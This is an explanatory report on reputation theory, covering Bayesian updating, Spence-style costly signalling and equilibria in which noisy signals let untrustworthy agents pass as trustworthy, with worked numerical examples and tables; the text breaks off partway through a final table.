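# Reputation, Noisy Signals and the Imitation of Trustworthy Agents

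## What are types, signals and reputations?

In economics and game theory, an agent's reputation is the probability that someone else assigns to it being trustworthy, given the evidence so far. Reputation theory covers exchanges in which one side knows something about itself that the other cannot check, such as its honesty or the quality of its goods. It describes how much the other side can learn from imperfect evidence, and how the informed side behaves when it knows its conduct will be used as evidence.

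Suppose a buyer on an online auction site wants a second-hand camera. The seller may describe it falsely, or take the money and never send it, and the buyer cannot check either before paying. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002), writing about eBay, say the seller's reputation helps with both problems by giving buyers reason to believe the description and expect delivery. Without some such reason, the whole market is at risk. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, cites George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", which showed how sellers' private knowledge can make a market fail even though both sides would gain from trade.

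The seller is the agent and the buyer is the observer (some papers write "receiver" or "principal"). The agent has a *type*, a lasting trait that it knows and the observer does not. Two types are enough for most purposes, good (meaning trustworthy) and bad. A *signal* is anything the observer sees that may depend on the agent's type or conduct, such as earlier buyers' ratings. *Noise* is random error between what the agent is or does and what the observer sees. For example, an honest seller's parcel may get lost in the post, or a dishonest seller's worn-out camera may happen to work for the first week. The *prior* is the observer's probability that the agent is good before any signal arrives. The *reputation* is the same probability after the observer has taken the signals into account.

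Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes this sense of reputation, which is a belief about what an agent is, from trust, which is an expectation about what the agent will do. Trust in Cabral's sense can exist without hidden types, because the threat of losing future business may be enough to keep a seller honest.

### From prior to reputation

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic that leads from the prior to the reputation, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In the form that Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, teach it, with the report's terms put in for theirs, the rule is

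odds of good after the signal = prior odds × P(signal if good) / P(signal if bad)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio. A factor above 1 is evidence that the agent is good, a factor below 1 is evidence that it isn't, and a factor of 1 leaves the observer's belief unchanged.

The prior matters as much as the accuracy of the signal. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that affects one person in 200. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by about 50. A patient who tests positive still has only about a 20% chance of being ill, because the disease is so rare.

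Let q be the signal's accuracy, the probability that it is correct, and assume q is the same for both types. More noise means a lower q. A good signal multiplies the odds that an agent is good by q/(1−q), so at q = 0.5 it leaves the odds unchanged. If half of all agents are good and q is 0.8, one good signal raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a reputation of 0.8. A second good signal with the same accuracy raises them to 16:1, a reputation of about 0.94, but only if the two signals are conditionally independent. This means that, for an agent of a given type, an error in one signal doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. If ten reviewers copy the first reviewer, their reviews fail this condition and add no information.

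The two types can have different error rates. In the simplest of Cabral's models, a good seller's product works with one probability and a bad seller's with a lower one. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and the seller is initially equally likely to be good or bad. A product that works multiplies the odds that the seller is good by 1.8 and raises the seller's reputation from 0.5 to 0.64, while a product that fails multiplies the odds by 0.2 and lowers the reputation to 0.17. Failure changes the belief much more than success does because bad sellers succeed half the time and good sellers rarely fail.

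### How much reputation is enough

A reputation matters to the observer when the observer has a decision to make. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, by the sociologist James Coleman, treats that decision as a bet. One of its examples is a banker at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who took a call one Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner. An Amsterdam yard would not release the owner's ship without £200,000 in cash. Within minutes the banker had arranged the payment, with no contract or other paperwork. He knew exactly what the bank could lose. He had a vaguer idea of what it could gain in future business from a grateful client, and he knew least about the probability of repayment.

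Coleman's rule for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk is to place trust when

P / (1−P) > L / G

where P is the probability that the other party is trustworthy, L the loss if it is not, and G the gain if it is. The left side is just the odds, so the rule joins directly onto Bayes' rule.

The later examples use the same numbers so that they can be compared. Half of all agents are good. The observer gains 2 by accepting a good agent, loses 3 by accepting a bad one, and gets nothing by refusing. L/G is then 3/2, so the observer needs odds of at least 3 to 2 that the agent is good, which is a reputation of 0.6, the *acceptance threshold*. The expected payoff gives the same threshold, since accepting an agent with reputation r yields 2r − 3(1−r), or 5r − 3, which is zero at r = 0.6.

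At the prior of 0.5, accepting has an expected payoff of −0.5, so an observer with no evidence refuses everyone, including the half who are trustworthy. A signal can change that decision only if its Bayes factor is at least 1.5. A single working product from the seller in the last example has a factor of 1.8, which is enough.

### What makes a signal honest

The agent may also act to influence the observer's verdict. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers this in the case of an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Spence, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, uses "indices" for observable attributes that the applicant cannot control, such as age. He reserves "signal" for those that the applicant can change at a cost, education above all.

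In his basic example, the employer sees each applicant's schooling exactly, without noise. A bad type (here, the less productive worker) produces 1 and a good type produces 2. Schooling adds nothing to output, and y units of it cost a bad type y and a good type y/2, counting money, time and tedium. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

- For the bad type, 1.5 units cost 1.5 and raise pay by 1, so it stays away.
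- For the good type, 1.5 units cost 0.75 and raise pay by 1, so it enrols.

The employer's guess turns out to be right about every applicant. In general, a signal sorts the types in this way when

cost to the good type < gain from passing for good < cost to the bad type

With Spence's numbers any requirement between 1 and 2 units satisfies both inequalities.

Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Signalling* that a signal can separate the good type from the bad even when it costs the good type nothing, as long as it costs the bad type enough. If it costs both types the same, the bad type copies whatever the good type does, and the signal no longer distinguishes them.

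The size of the prize matters too. In Rasmusen's example, low-ability workers produce 2 and high-ability workers 5.5. One unit of education, the most that anyone can acquire, costs the low-ability workers 4 and the high-ability workers about 1.45. The prize for passing as high-ability is 3.5, which is less than 4, so the low-ability workers don't try. If the output of the high-ability workers rises to 12, the prize becomes 10, the low-ability workers gain by getting educated too, and the separation disappears. A reliable signal can therefore become unreliable when the prize grows, even if it is as hard as before for low-ability workers to produce. An employer who could demand more than 2.5 units of education would deter them again, since 2.5 units cost them 10, but this works only if such a demanding signal exists. Spence shows that it may not. If schooling in his example comes only in lumps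 of one unit or three, one unit doesn't keep the bad types out and three cost the good types more than they gain, so no useful signal is available even though schooling costs the good types less.

Job applicants in Spence's model look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. The cost of the signal takes the place of the reputation for reliability that people can build when they deal repeatedly.

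### Separating, pooling and semi-separating equilibria

In Spence's account, an equilibrium is a set of beliefs that confirms itself. The employer's beliefs determine the wages it offers, the wages determine who gets schooling, and the productivity of the people hired then matches what the employer believed. Game theorists classify equilibria by how similarly the types act. In a *separating equilibrium* they act differently, as they do at 1.5 units. In a *pooling equilibrium* they act alike, so the signal carries no information about type. In a *semi-separating equilibrium* some bad types imitate the good ones, or all of them do some of the time.

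All three appear in Spence's example when half the workers are good, the employer treats anyone with less than the required schooling as bad, and the amount required varies. The middle row extends his arithmetic.

| Schooling required | Who acquires it | Reputation of those who have it | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both types | 0.5 | Pooling |
| 0.8 | All good types, a quarter of bad types | 0.8 | Semi-separating |
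| 1.5 | Good types only | 1 | Separating |

When the requirement is 0.4 units, everyone enrols and earns the average product, 1.5. A bad type who dropped out would save 0.4 but lose 0.5 in pay. Spence remarks that such a job requirement can persist indefinitely even though it conveys no information.

When schooling costs bad types 0.8 units, a quarter of them imitate the good types in equilibrium. If none enrolled, schooled workers would earn the full wage of 2, and a bad type could gain 1 by enrolling at a cost of 0.8. If all enrolled, the wage would fall to 1.5 and they would net only 0.7, against 1 without schooling. When a quarter enrol, the average product of schooled workers is 1.8, so a bad type nets 1 whether or not it enrols. Cabral's model of sellers who can put an established brand name on a new product has the same structure. Good sellers always use the name, and bad sellers use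 it with probability ξ. If μ is the probability that the seller is good before the choice, the reputation of a seller who uses the name is μ / (μ + (1−μ)ξ). With μ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.25, that is 0.8, as in the table.

Costs alone do not determine which equilibrium occurs. If employers see no significance in schooling and pay everyone 1.5, nobody enrols, so employers never meet a schooled worker who might change their minds. This is also an equilibrium, but it depends entirely on what employers would think of such a worker. Rasmusen, drawing on work by Cho and Kreps, doubts that such beliefs are sensible. In his first example, a low-ability worker would lose by getting educated even if every employer then believed the worker had high ability, so an employer who met an educated worker should conclude that the worker had high ability. The same reasoning counts against the table's first row, where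 a bad type nets 1.1 and a good type 1.3, if workers can acquire more schooling than the job requires. If a worker with a full unit of schooling were taken for good and paid 2, a bad type would net only 1 but a good type 1.5, so employers should conclude that anyone with that much schooling is good. Taken further, the argument also rules out the middle row, leaving only separation at 1 unit, the lowest requirement that keeps bad types out.

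Separation can leave both types of agent worse off. With the signal at 1.5 units, good types net 1.25 and bad types net 1, but both would have received 1.5 if nobody had signalled. This is partly because the employer hires everybody for the same work anyway, so knowing who is who adds nothing to output. An observer who gains 2 from a good agent and loses 3 on a bad one would benefit from telling them apart, because it could turn the bad ones away.

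### Noise about what an agent is, and noise about what it does

Spence's employer sees schooling perfectly. Most observers see something blurrier, and a good deal depends on what the blur is about.

Some signals respond to the agent's type alone. Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of a blush. Blushing may embarrass a liar at the time, but a person known to blush can profit in dealings that require trust. Agents do not choose whether they blush, just as patients do not choose their medical test readings, so a bad type can pass only by luck. The signal is noisy because some liars do not blush and some honest people blush for no reason. Its Bayes factor is fixed, and the seller has no active part to play, as Cabral says of his model with fixed success rates.

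Other signals, such as a delivery or a grade that a student earns by effort, depend on conduct. In Cabral's richer models, the seller chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes the product more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it. This gives a bad type a second way to pass as a good one. It can make the effort to behave well, which is *imitation* in the strict sense, although noise may still spoil the result.

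Imitation changes what the observer can infer. Suppose good types always behave well and the observer sees conduct correctly nine times in ten. If no bad types imitate them, a good signal has a Bayes factor of 9. If half of the bad types imitate, a bad type produces a good signal half the time, and the factor falls to 1.8. If all of them imitate, the factor is 1, and even a perfectly accurate observer could not tell the types apart, because they behave identically. Accuracy also affects how much bad types gain from behaving well, and so how many of them do it, whereas it has no such effect on blushing, which is involuntary.

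The boundary between the two kinds can move. Spence observes that people could buy a house to look creditworthy, but nobody does so for that reason because the cost far exceeds what they would gain in the loan market. House ownership therefore works like a fixed trait in that market, but it would stop doing so if loans became valuable enough to justify the purchase.

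## How does noise let an untrustworthy agent pass as trustworthy?

When agents don't choose their signals, a bad agent's chance of passing by luck depends on how accurate the signal is. Suppose the observer keeps the acceptance threshold of 0.6 and takes one reading from each of 1,000 agents, half of them good.

| Accuracy | Good types with a good reading | Bad types with a good reading | Reputation after a good reading |
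|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.7 |
| 0.55 | 275 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 0.55 |

A bad type has a 10% chance of a good reading when accuracy is 0.9 and a 30% chance when it is 0.7. The observer accepts agents with good readings in both cases, so the extra noise triples the number of bad types accepted. At an accuracy of 0.55, even more bad types get good readings, but the observer refuses everybody because a good reading gives an agent a reputation of only 0.55, which is below the threshold.

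The prior matters too. If 800 of the 1,000 agents are good, the odds start at 4 to 1. At an accuracy of 0.9, a bad reading cuts them to 4 to 9, and the observer refuses. At 0.7, a bad reading cuts them only to 12 to 7, a reputation of 0.63, so the observer accepts even agents with bad readings, and all 200 bad types get through. When a signal is very noisy, the observer relies almost entirely on the prior, so either every bad type passes or none does, depending on whether the prior alone is enough for acceptance.

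### What repeated readings restore

An observer can undo much of the effect of noise by taking more than one reading. Starting from even odds, two good readings at 0.9 accuracy give odds of 81 to 1 that the agent is good. At 0.7, each good reading multiplies the odds by only 7/3. Five in a row give 69 to 1 and six give 161 to 1, so it takes six good readings at 0.7 to match two at 0.9.

Requiring an unbroken run of good readings would exclude many good types. A good type gets two good readings in a row 81% of the time at 0.9 accuracy, but six in a row only 12% of the time at 0.7. It is better to track the lead of good readings over bad ones, which is all that matters when both types have the same error rate, because one bad reading then cancels one good reading. A good type needs 2.5 readings on average to get two ahead at 0.9, and 15 to get six ahead at 0.7. Even with unlimited readings,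 only one bad type in 161 would ever get six ahead at 0.7. An observer who can take enough extra readings can therefore make up for the noise.

This arithmetic holds only if the test's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the test misreads one agent in ten the same way every time, because some honest people always look shifty and some liars always look honest. The liars in that tenth will pass however often the observer looks, and no run of good readings can raise the odds that an agent is honest above 9 to 1.

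### A model of conscience

Frank's 1987 model concerns a signal with this kind of lasting error. The model is meant to show whether people with a conscience could do well, in purely material terms, among people who cheat whenever they can get away with it.

Two people meet once to run a joint venture, and neither can punish the other afterwards. The good types are honest and never cheat, while the bad types always do. 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review that works through the whole model, uses payoffs that rise in equal steps:

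| | Honest partner | Cheating partner |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an honest person | 3 | 1 |
| Payoff to a cheat | 4 | 2 |

Cheating earns a player 1 more whoever the partner is, so two cheats get 2 each when they could have had 3. A player who doubts a partner can instead choose a more limited venture, in which each sees everything the other does and always gets 2.

People give off signs of their character in their voice, posture and eye movements, which the model adds up into a score. Honest people average 3 and cheats average 2, but chance can raise or lower anyone's score by up to 2 points. Cheats therefore score between 0 and 4, and honest people between 1 and 5. Anyone who scores above 4 must be honest and anyone who scores below 1 must be a cheat, but a score in between could belong to either. The probability that it belongs to an honest person depends on the share of honest people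 in the population. For a score of 3, the probability is 0.81 if 70% of the population is honest, but only 0.44 if 30% is.

Compared with the limited venture, an honest person gains 1 by trusting another honest person and loses 1 by trusting a cheat. By Coleman's rule, they should therefore trust only a partner who is more likely than not to be honest. If half the population is honest, the partner must score at least 2.5. The cutoff rises to 3 when 35% are honest and falls to 2 when 65% are.

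Everyone wants the partner with the highest score, and the highest scorers have no reason to accept anyone but each other. People therefore pair off from the top, each with someone of about the same score. This makes a high score valuable to its owner, honest or not. A cheat who happens to score 3.5 gets a probably honest partner who also scores 3.5, whom the cheat can then exploit.

In a venture that requires trust, a cheat earns 1 more than an honest person with the same score. Honest people can make up for this because they score higher on average, so they get into such ventures more often and with better partners. Frank assumes that the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common, as in natural selection. How common each type becomes depends on the noise.

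Without noise, honest people would always find one another and earn 3. Cheats would have only each other as partners, so they would earn 2 and die out.

If the scores were useless, both types would meet the same mix of partners. Cheats would earn 1 more in every venture, so honest people would become rarer, and they would eventually disappear if there were no limited venture. When the limited venture is available, honest people stop trusting anyone once they are less than half the population. From then on everybody earns 2, honest or not, so some honest people may survive.

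With overlapping scores, the rarer type does better. When nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people who score above 4 can safely work together for 3 each, and everybody else settles for 2. Honest people then average about 2.1 and cheats 2. When nearly everyone is honest, the cutoff drops to 1, and all but the lowest-scoring cheats find honest partners to exploit. Cheats then average more than 3.7, and honest people 3. On these figures, the two averages are equal when about half the population is honest, and the population settles at that mix.

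Reading other people's scores takes effort, which 鵜野 represents in the full model by subtracting 0.25 from the payoff of anyone who does it. To trust a partner, an honest person now needs a probability of at least 0.625 that the partner is honest, up from 0.5. If more than 87.5% of people are honest, nobody looks at scores, because trusting at random yields a higher payoff than choosing carefully. Cheats then multiply until looking is worthwhile again. By 鵜野's approximate calculation, the population settles with between 50% and 60% honest, a larger share than when looking takes no effort. Everyone who looks loses some payoff, but the higher cutoff shuts more cheats than honest people out of the ventures that require trust.

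Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching page on the same model, gives the opposite result, that costlier detection means more defectors. That is correct if a single look reveals a partner's type for certain. If looking costs C, honest people keep doing it until cheats make up only C/2 of the population, when trusting at random works just as well. Cheats are then one-eighth of the population at a cost of 0.25 and one-quarter at a cost of 0.5. A small cost can reduce the share of cheats only when a look leaves some doubt, because it makes people choosier. A large cost is bad for honest people either way. At a cost of 1, looking uses up everything two honest people could gain by trusting each other.

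### When bad types choose whether to imitate

In the conscience model, a cheat's chance of looking honest is fixed. In Fearon's (2013) *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, it depends on whether a bad type decides to imitate a good one and whether the observer decides to check. One example is a teenager with a fake ID in a liquor store.

Imitating a good type takes effort, and the amount varies among bad types. An imitator gains v by passing and loses c if caught. The observer loses d by checking and l by letting an imitator through. A check never flags a good type, but it misses an imitator with probability p, which is the source of the noise. The good types do nothing special here and the observer has to do the sorting, unlike in Spence's job market, where the good types have to prove themselves and the employer can't investigate.

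Checking pays when

share of imitators among those who claim to be good > d / (l × (1−p))

The observer stops checking if imitators fall below this share, which leads more bad types to imitate, and checks more if they rise above it, which leads fewer to do so. In an equilibrium where the observer checks some people but not all, imitators make up exactly this share. In Fearon's simulations, where the two sides learn by trial and error, they soon reach this equilibrium, provided the observer doesn't swing between checking everyone and no one.

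In the simulated example, 40% of people are bad types, and the effort of imitating is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Passing is worth 1, getting caught carries a penalty of 5, and a check catches half of the imitators it is used on. The loss from making a check is a tenth of the loss from missing an imitator, so checking is worthwhile once more than 20% of claimants are imitators. Only the accuracy of the checks varies in the table.

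| Chance that a check catches an imitator | Bad types who imitate | Imitators who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |

Most imitators get through even when checks are perfect, because there are so few of them that the observer checks only about one claimant in seven. Noisier checks lead to more imitation because they give the observer less reason to check. When noise reaches 0.2, the observer stops checking and every untrustworthy agent imitates.

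In the middle row, doubling the value of passing doesn't change the share of bad types who imitate, but the observer checks 46% of claimants instead of 21%. Doubling the harm that a missed imitator does to the observer cuts the share who imitate from 38% to 17%. As long as the observer checks some claimants and not others, the amount of imitation depends on how much a missed imitator harms the observer, not on how much bad types gain from passing.

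The number of potential imitators matters in a similar way. If fewer than a fifth of people in this example were bad types, the observer would never check and every bad type would imitate. Imitators make up 15% of the whole population when 40% of people are bad types, but only 12.5% when half are, because the observer is more alert.

Fearon concludes that moderately accurate detection may keep imitation rare even when the stakes are enormous, provided that a bad type who was sure to be checked would stay away. This requires pv < (1−p)c, where p is the chance that a check misses an imitator, v is the prize for passing and c is the penalty for being caught. In the example, the condition holds as long as checks miss fewer than five imitators in six. It is much harder to meet when the prize is large compared with the penalty. A person who expects to be killed anyway loses little by trying to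 pass and failing, so even a slim chance may be worth taking. If the condition fails, sufficiently high stakes lead the observer to check everyone, and raising the stakes further brings more imitation.

The observer would do better still by committing in advance to check every claimant. Suppose the observer loses 1 for each missed imitator and 0.1 for each check. The observer in the middle row then loses 0.2 per claimant on average. With the commitment, no bad type in the example would try to pass as trustworthy, and the loss would fall to 0.1, all of it from checking. But the observer would then catch nobody and be tempted to stop checking. To resist that temptation, the observer needs something like a shop's standing policy of asking every customer for ID.

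Real inspectors don't always fit the model well. If lying on a tax return takes no effort and an audit always finds the lie, the model's audit rate is v/(v+c), where v is what a taxpayer gains by cheating and c is what they lose if caught. Fearon puts the actual American rate at about one return in 130. For the model to fit, most taxpayers would have to think they'd lose about 130 times as much by getting caught as they'd gain by cheating. Fearon guesses that Congress keeps audits rare because voters dislike them.

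An imitator who passes usually leaves no trace. The observer in the model knows how often checks fail, but a real observer sees only the checks that succeed and may overestimate how reliable checks are. If so, it will check too little, and bad types who share news with each other will take advantage. Isolated bad types who face heavy penalties may be too cautious to try, and never find out how easily they would have passed.

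### How hard are signs of character to fake?

Frank's result depends on cheats being unable to copy the signs of honesty perfectly. As 鵜野 explains the argument, emotions produce these signs involuntarily, and copying them takes resources and never quite succeeds. A comparison from nature is the viceroy butterfly, which in the textbook account has the monarch's wing pattern but not its poison. The two species live side by side because the copy is imperfect but predators would have to look very closely to notice.

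Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions by involuntary expressions. He writes that game theorists call this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, that Darwin considered it at length and rejected it, and that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. Such reports are evidence against a sign that never fails, but the conscience model needs only a sign that beats chance, which experimenters can test by asking strangers to guess who will cheat. The model also allows for successful deceit, since some cheats in it score 3.5 and find victims.

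A more serious problem would arise if the model included a third type, one that cheats but has an average score of 3, like an honest person. It would attract the same partners as an honest person and earn 1 more in every venture that required trust. It would therefore outgrow the honest type, and a high score would gradually stop indicating honesty. The model excludes this type by assuming that honesty and a higher average score always occur together. Biologists call a visible mark of this kind a "green beard", and they have the same worry about how long it could stay reliable.

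A defender can reply that one emotion produces both the reluctance to cheat and the blush, so a mutation can't remove the reluctance and keep the blush. This is plausible for blushing, which few people can control, but less so for a steady gaze or a warm voice, which people can practise.

Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, accept that evolution favours people who look more committed than they are, and so assume that others see a person's type only through noise. In their model, a person known to be vengeful can do business more safely because partners are afraid to cheat, but taking revenge leaves the avenger worse off, and the provocation is sometimes an accident. Partners misjudge who is vengeful with some probability below one half, so this model, too, assumes that looks remain at least somewhat informative. In one long-run equilibrium, vengeful and meek people both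 survive and trade to their mutual benefit. In the other, only the meek survive and nobody gains from trade. Noise can therefore sustain two types in this quite different setting, though here it isn't guaranteed to.

The signs that have proved hardest to fake may have little to do with emotion. The roles in Fearon's model imply no moral judgment, and he applies it to genocide, where the people trying to pass are the victims. Surprisingly few Tutsis seem to have tried to pass as Hutus in Rwanda in 1994, although he warns that nobody knows the numbers. Official identity cards stated each person's tribe, and villagers knew one another's names and family histories. In Nazi-occupied Europe, circumcision identified Jewish men and boys, and most of the Jews who survived by passing were women. Fearon infers that this kind of imitation can be common only in cities and mass societies, where people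 deal with strangers whose past they don't know.

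## Does noise make deliberate imitation more or less worthwhile?

In Fearon's model, bad types decide whether to imitate, but good types have no decision to make. In a sale or a job, good types also have to make an effort, and the observer sees a noisy result of the agent's actions. Noise then makes luck more useful to a bad type but effort less useful.

If q is again the signal's accuracy, an agent who behaves well gets a good signal with probability q, and one who behaves badly gets one with probability 1 − q. Behaving well therefore raises the chance of a good signal by

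q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At q = 0.9, effort raises a bad type's chance of a good signal from 10% to 90%. At q = 0.7, it raises the chance only from 30% to 70%, and at q = 0.5 it has no effect. Whether imitation is worthwhile depends on the size of this increase, the cost of the effort, and how often the observer accepts agents with good signals.

### One example at several levels of noise

The prior (0.5), the observer's stakes (a gain of 2 or a loss of 3) and the acceptance threshold (0.6) are unchanged. Acceptance gives either type of agent a payoff of 1. Behaving well reduces a good type's payoff by 0.3 and a bad type's by 0.5.

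When q = 0.7 and the observer accepts only agents with a good signal, behaving well raises an agent's chance of acceptance by 0.4. That is enough to make up for the 0.3 a good type gives up by behaving well, but not the 0.5 a bad type would give up. Good types therefore behave well and bad types don't, so a good signal gives an agent a reputation of 0.7. This is above the threshold, so the observer is right to accept. A good type's payoff is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. A bad type gets a good signal by luck 30% of the time, so its payoff is 0.30. The observer's payoff per agent is (0.5 × 0.7 × 2) − (0.5 × 0.3 × 3), or 0.25.

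At q = 0.9 this pattern no longer holds. If the observer accepted every good signal, behaving well would raise the chance of acceptance by 0.8, and every bad type would imitate. A good signal would then leave an agent's reputation at 0.5, and the observer would refuse everyone. In equilibrium only some bad types imitate, and the observer accepts only some good signals.

- Bad types must do equally well by imitating and by not bothering. If the observer accepts a good signal with probability a, imitation raises the chance of acceptance by 0.8a. Setting this equal to the cost of 0.5 gives a = 0.625.
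- The observer must do equally well by accepting a good signal and by refusing it, so the reputation after a good signal must be exactly 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. Good types get good signals 90% of the time, so bad types must get them 60% of the time. If a share m of bad types imitate, 0.1 + 0.8m = 0.6, which gives m = 0.625.

The two numbers are equal only by coincidence. A good type nets 0.9 × 0.625 − 0.3, or about 0.26. A bad type nets about 0.06 whether it imitates or not. The observer nets 0 because, at the threshold, its gains from good types equal its losses on bad ones.

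At q = 0.6, behaving well adds at most 0.2 to the chance of acceptance, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile for either type. Neither type makes the effort, so good signals occur only by chance and the observer refuses everyone.

| Accuracy | Bad types who imitate | Good signals accepted | Good type's payoff | Bad type's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
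| 0.9 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 83% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.7 | None | 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone does better when the signal's accuracy is 0.7 than when it is 0.9. Out of 1,000 agents, the observer accepts 350 good types and 150 bad ones at 0.7, and about 281 good types and 188 bad ones at 0.9. All the bad types accepted at 0.7 get through by luck, whereas at 0.9 only one in sixteen does and the rest are imitators.

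The table assumes that good types behave well whenever they benefit from it, but there are other equilibria. At any accuracy, there is an equilibrium in which nobody behaves well, because the observer then has no reason to accept anyone and no single agent can gain by making an effort. At an accuracy of 0.9, there is also another in which one in sixteen good types behaves well, no bad types do, and the observer accepts 37.5% of good signals. Both types then get a net payoff of about 0.04.

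### When does noise deter only the bad types?

For noise to keep bad types from imitating without putting off the good ones, the accuracy has to satisfy

cost to the good type < (2q − 1) × value of acceptance < cost to the bad type

This is Spence's condition for an honest signal, with the reward reduced to account for noise. In the example, it holds for accuracies between 0.65 and 0.75. The observer's payoff rises from 0.125 at the bottom of that range to 0.375 at the top, so more accuracy helps as long as bad types don't imitate. Just above 0.75, half of the bad types start to imitate and the payoff drops to 0.

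A larger prize can make imitation worthwhile despite the noise. If acceptance were worth 2, bad types would imitate at an accuracy of 0.7, and only an accuracy below 0.625 would deter them. Noise could then deter imitation without making the signal useless only at accuracies between 0.6 and 0.625, because below 0.6 even an agent with a good signal falls short of the acceptance threshold.

### Noise and the number of equilibria

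Noise also restricts what the observer can reasonably believe. Spence's example had several equilibria because employers never saw some amounts of schooling, so nothing tested their beliefs about those amounts. If random error can turn any choice into any reading, every reading sometimes occurs, and Bayes' rule determines what the observer should conclude from it.

An early model of this kind concerns limit pricing, the practice of keeping prices low to convince a potential competitor that a market isn't worth entering. In *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, Mirman and Matthews (1983) assume that random shifts in demand affect the price after the established firm has acted, so the price gives the competitor only statistical information about what the firm knows. The equilibrium can be unique, unlike in standard signalling models, and it depends on the competitor's prior beliefs. Mirman and Matthews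 also work out when the threat of entry leads to limit pricing and makes entry less likely.

Jeitschko and Normann, who also tested noisy signalling in the laboratory, stress this dependence on the prior. Without noise, each type's behaviour within a given kind of equilibrium generally doesn't depend on how common that type is. Spence's requirement of 1.5 units of schooling separates the types whether good workers are common or rare. In the worked example at q = 0.7, separation requires a large enough share of good agents. If only 30% were good, even a good signal would raise an agent's reputation only to 0.5. The observer would refuse everyone, and good types would stop making the effort.

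Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, use noise to choose among the equilibria of signaling models without noise. They add a small error to the observer's perception of the signal and discard any equilibrium that doesn't survive it. When the observer has only two options, such as accepting and refusing, a continuum of equilibria may pass a standard test of plausibility, but often only one survives the added noise.

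### How a small error can undo separation

Even a tiny error can make signals uninformative, as Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014) show in *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal*. In their models, the only equilibrium that survives arbitrarily small noise is the one where every type sends the minimum signal and the observer learns nothing.

In their two-type example, the bad type is worth 1 and the good type 2. Each chooses a message between 0 and 1. Sending a message of size m reduces the bad type's payoff by m and the good type's by m/2. The observer sees the message with a normally distributed error added, and gives the sender a reward equal to its best estimate of the sender's worth.

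Suppose half the senders are good, good types send 1, bad types send 0, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading well above 0.5 then almost certainly comes from a good type. A good type that cuts its message from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.05 and loses less than 0.0001 in expected reward, because an error large enough to make 0.9 look like a bad type's message is very rare. The good type therefore makes the cut. A smaller error makes such a cut safer, wherever above zero the message started. The two types also cannot settle on messages that are just far enough apart to distinguish, because with a tiny error the good type's message would be so easy to send that bad types would copy it.

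Without noise, separation could survive in this example. An observer who expected exactly 1 and saw 0.9 might take the sender for a bad type, so good types would keep sending 1 to avoid this. Small errors remove the threat, because an observer who expects them reads 0.9 as a slightly garbled 1.

The result depends on two assumptions: that there are only a few types, with gaps between them, and that the observer's response changes smoothly with its belief. *Stochastic Signaling* (Truyts 2012) explains that an observer who can only accept or refuse instead uses a cutoff and accepts every reading above it. A good type that aims just above the cutoff can't safely reduce its effort, because that is where a small reduction is most likely to get it refused.

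### How more precision can harm the observer

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an observer who can only approve or reject. Their agents differ by degrees. An agent of type θ pays e/θ for an effort of e, so effort costs higher types less, and approval is worth 1 to every type. The observer sees

s = e + ε/ρ

where ε is a random error and ρ is the precision of the test. Only types above some boundary are worth approving, and without a signal the observer would reject everybody.

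The equilibrium comes about in three steps.

1. A higher signal is better news about the agent, so the observer sets a standard and approves anyone whose signal exceeds it.
2. A little effort is nearly useless to an agent far below the standard. An agent therefore either makes no effort and hopes for luck, or aims above the standard to leave a margin for bad luck. Types above a certain cutoff choose to aim.
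3. The observer sets the standard at the point where the average applicant with exactly that signal is worth nothing to it, so that approving and rejecting pay the same.

If the test is precise enough, there is an equilibrium in which the cutoff lies below the boundary between bad and good types, so all the good types and the better bad types make an effort. There is always a second equilibrium in which nobody makes an effort and the observer rejects everyone. As the noise vanishes, only these two equilibria remain.

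An increase in precision changes the observer's payoff in the first of these equilibria in three ways:

- Fewer of the bad types who make no effort get through by luck.
- More of the agents who do make an effort get approved, because fewer of them fail through bad luck. Most are good types at first, but some are bad.
- Effort becomes a safer investment, so more bad types make it.

The last of these is the strategic effect. Si and Zhou illustrate the balance with types spread evenly between 5 and 15, where approving an agent of type θ is worth θ − 11 to the observer. The boundary is therefore 11. If the errors follow a two-sided exponential distribution, their equations give these results:

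| Average size of error | Lowest type that makes an effort | Approval rate without effort | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 11.0 | 10% | 0.43 |
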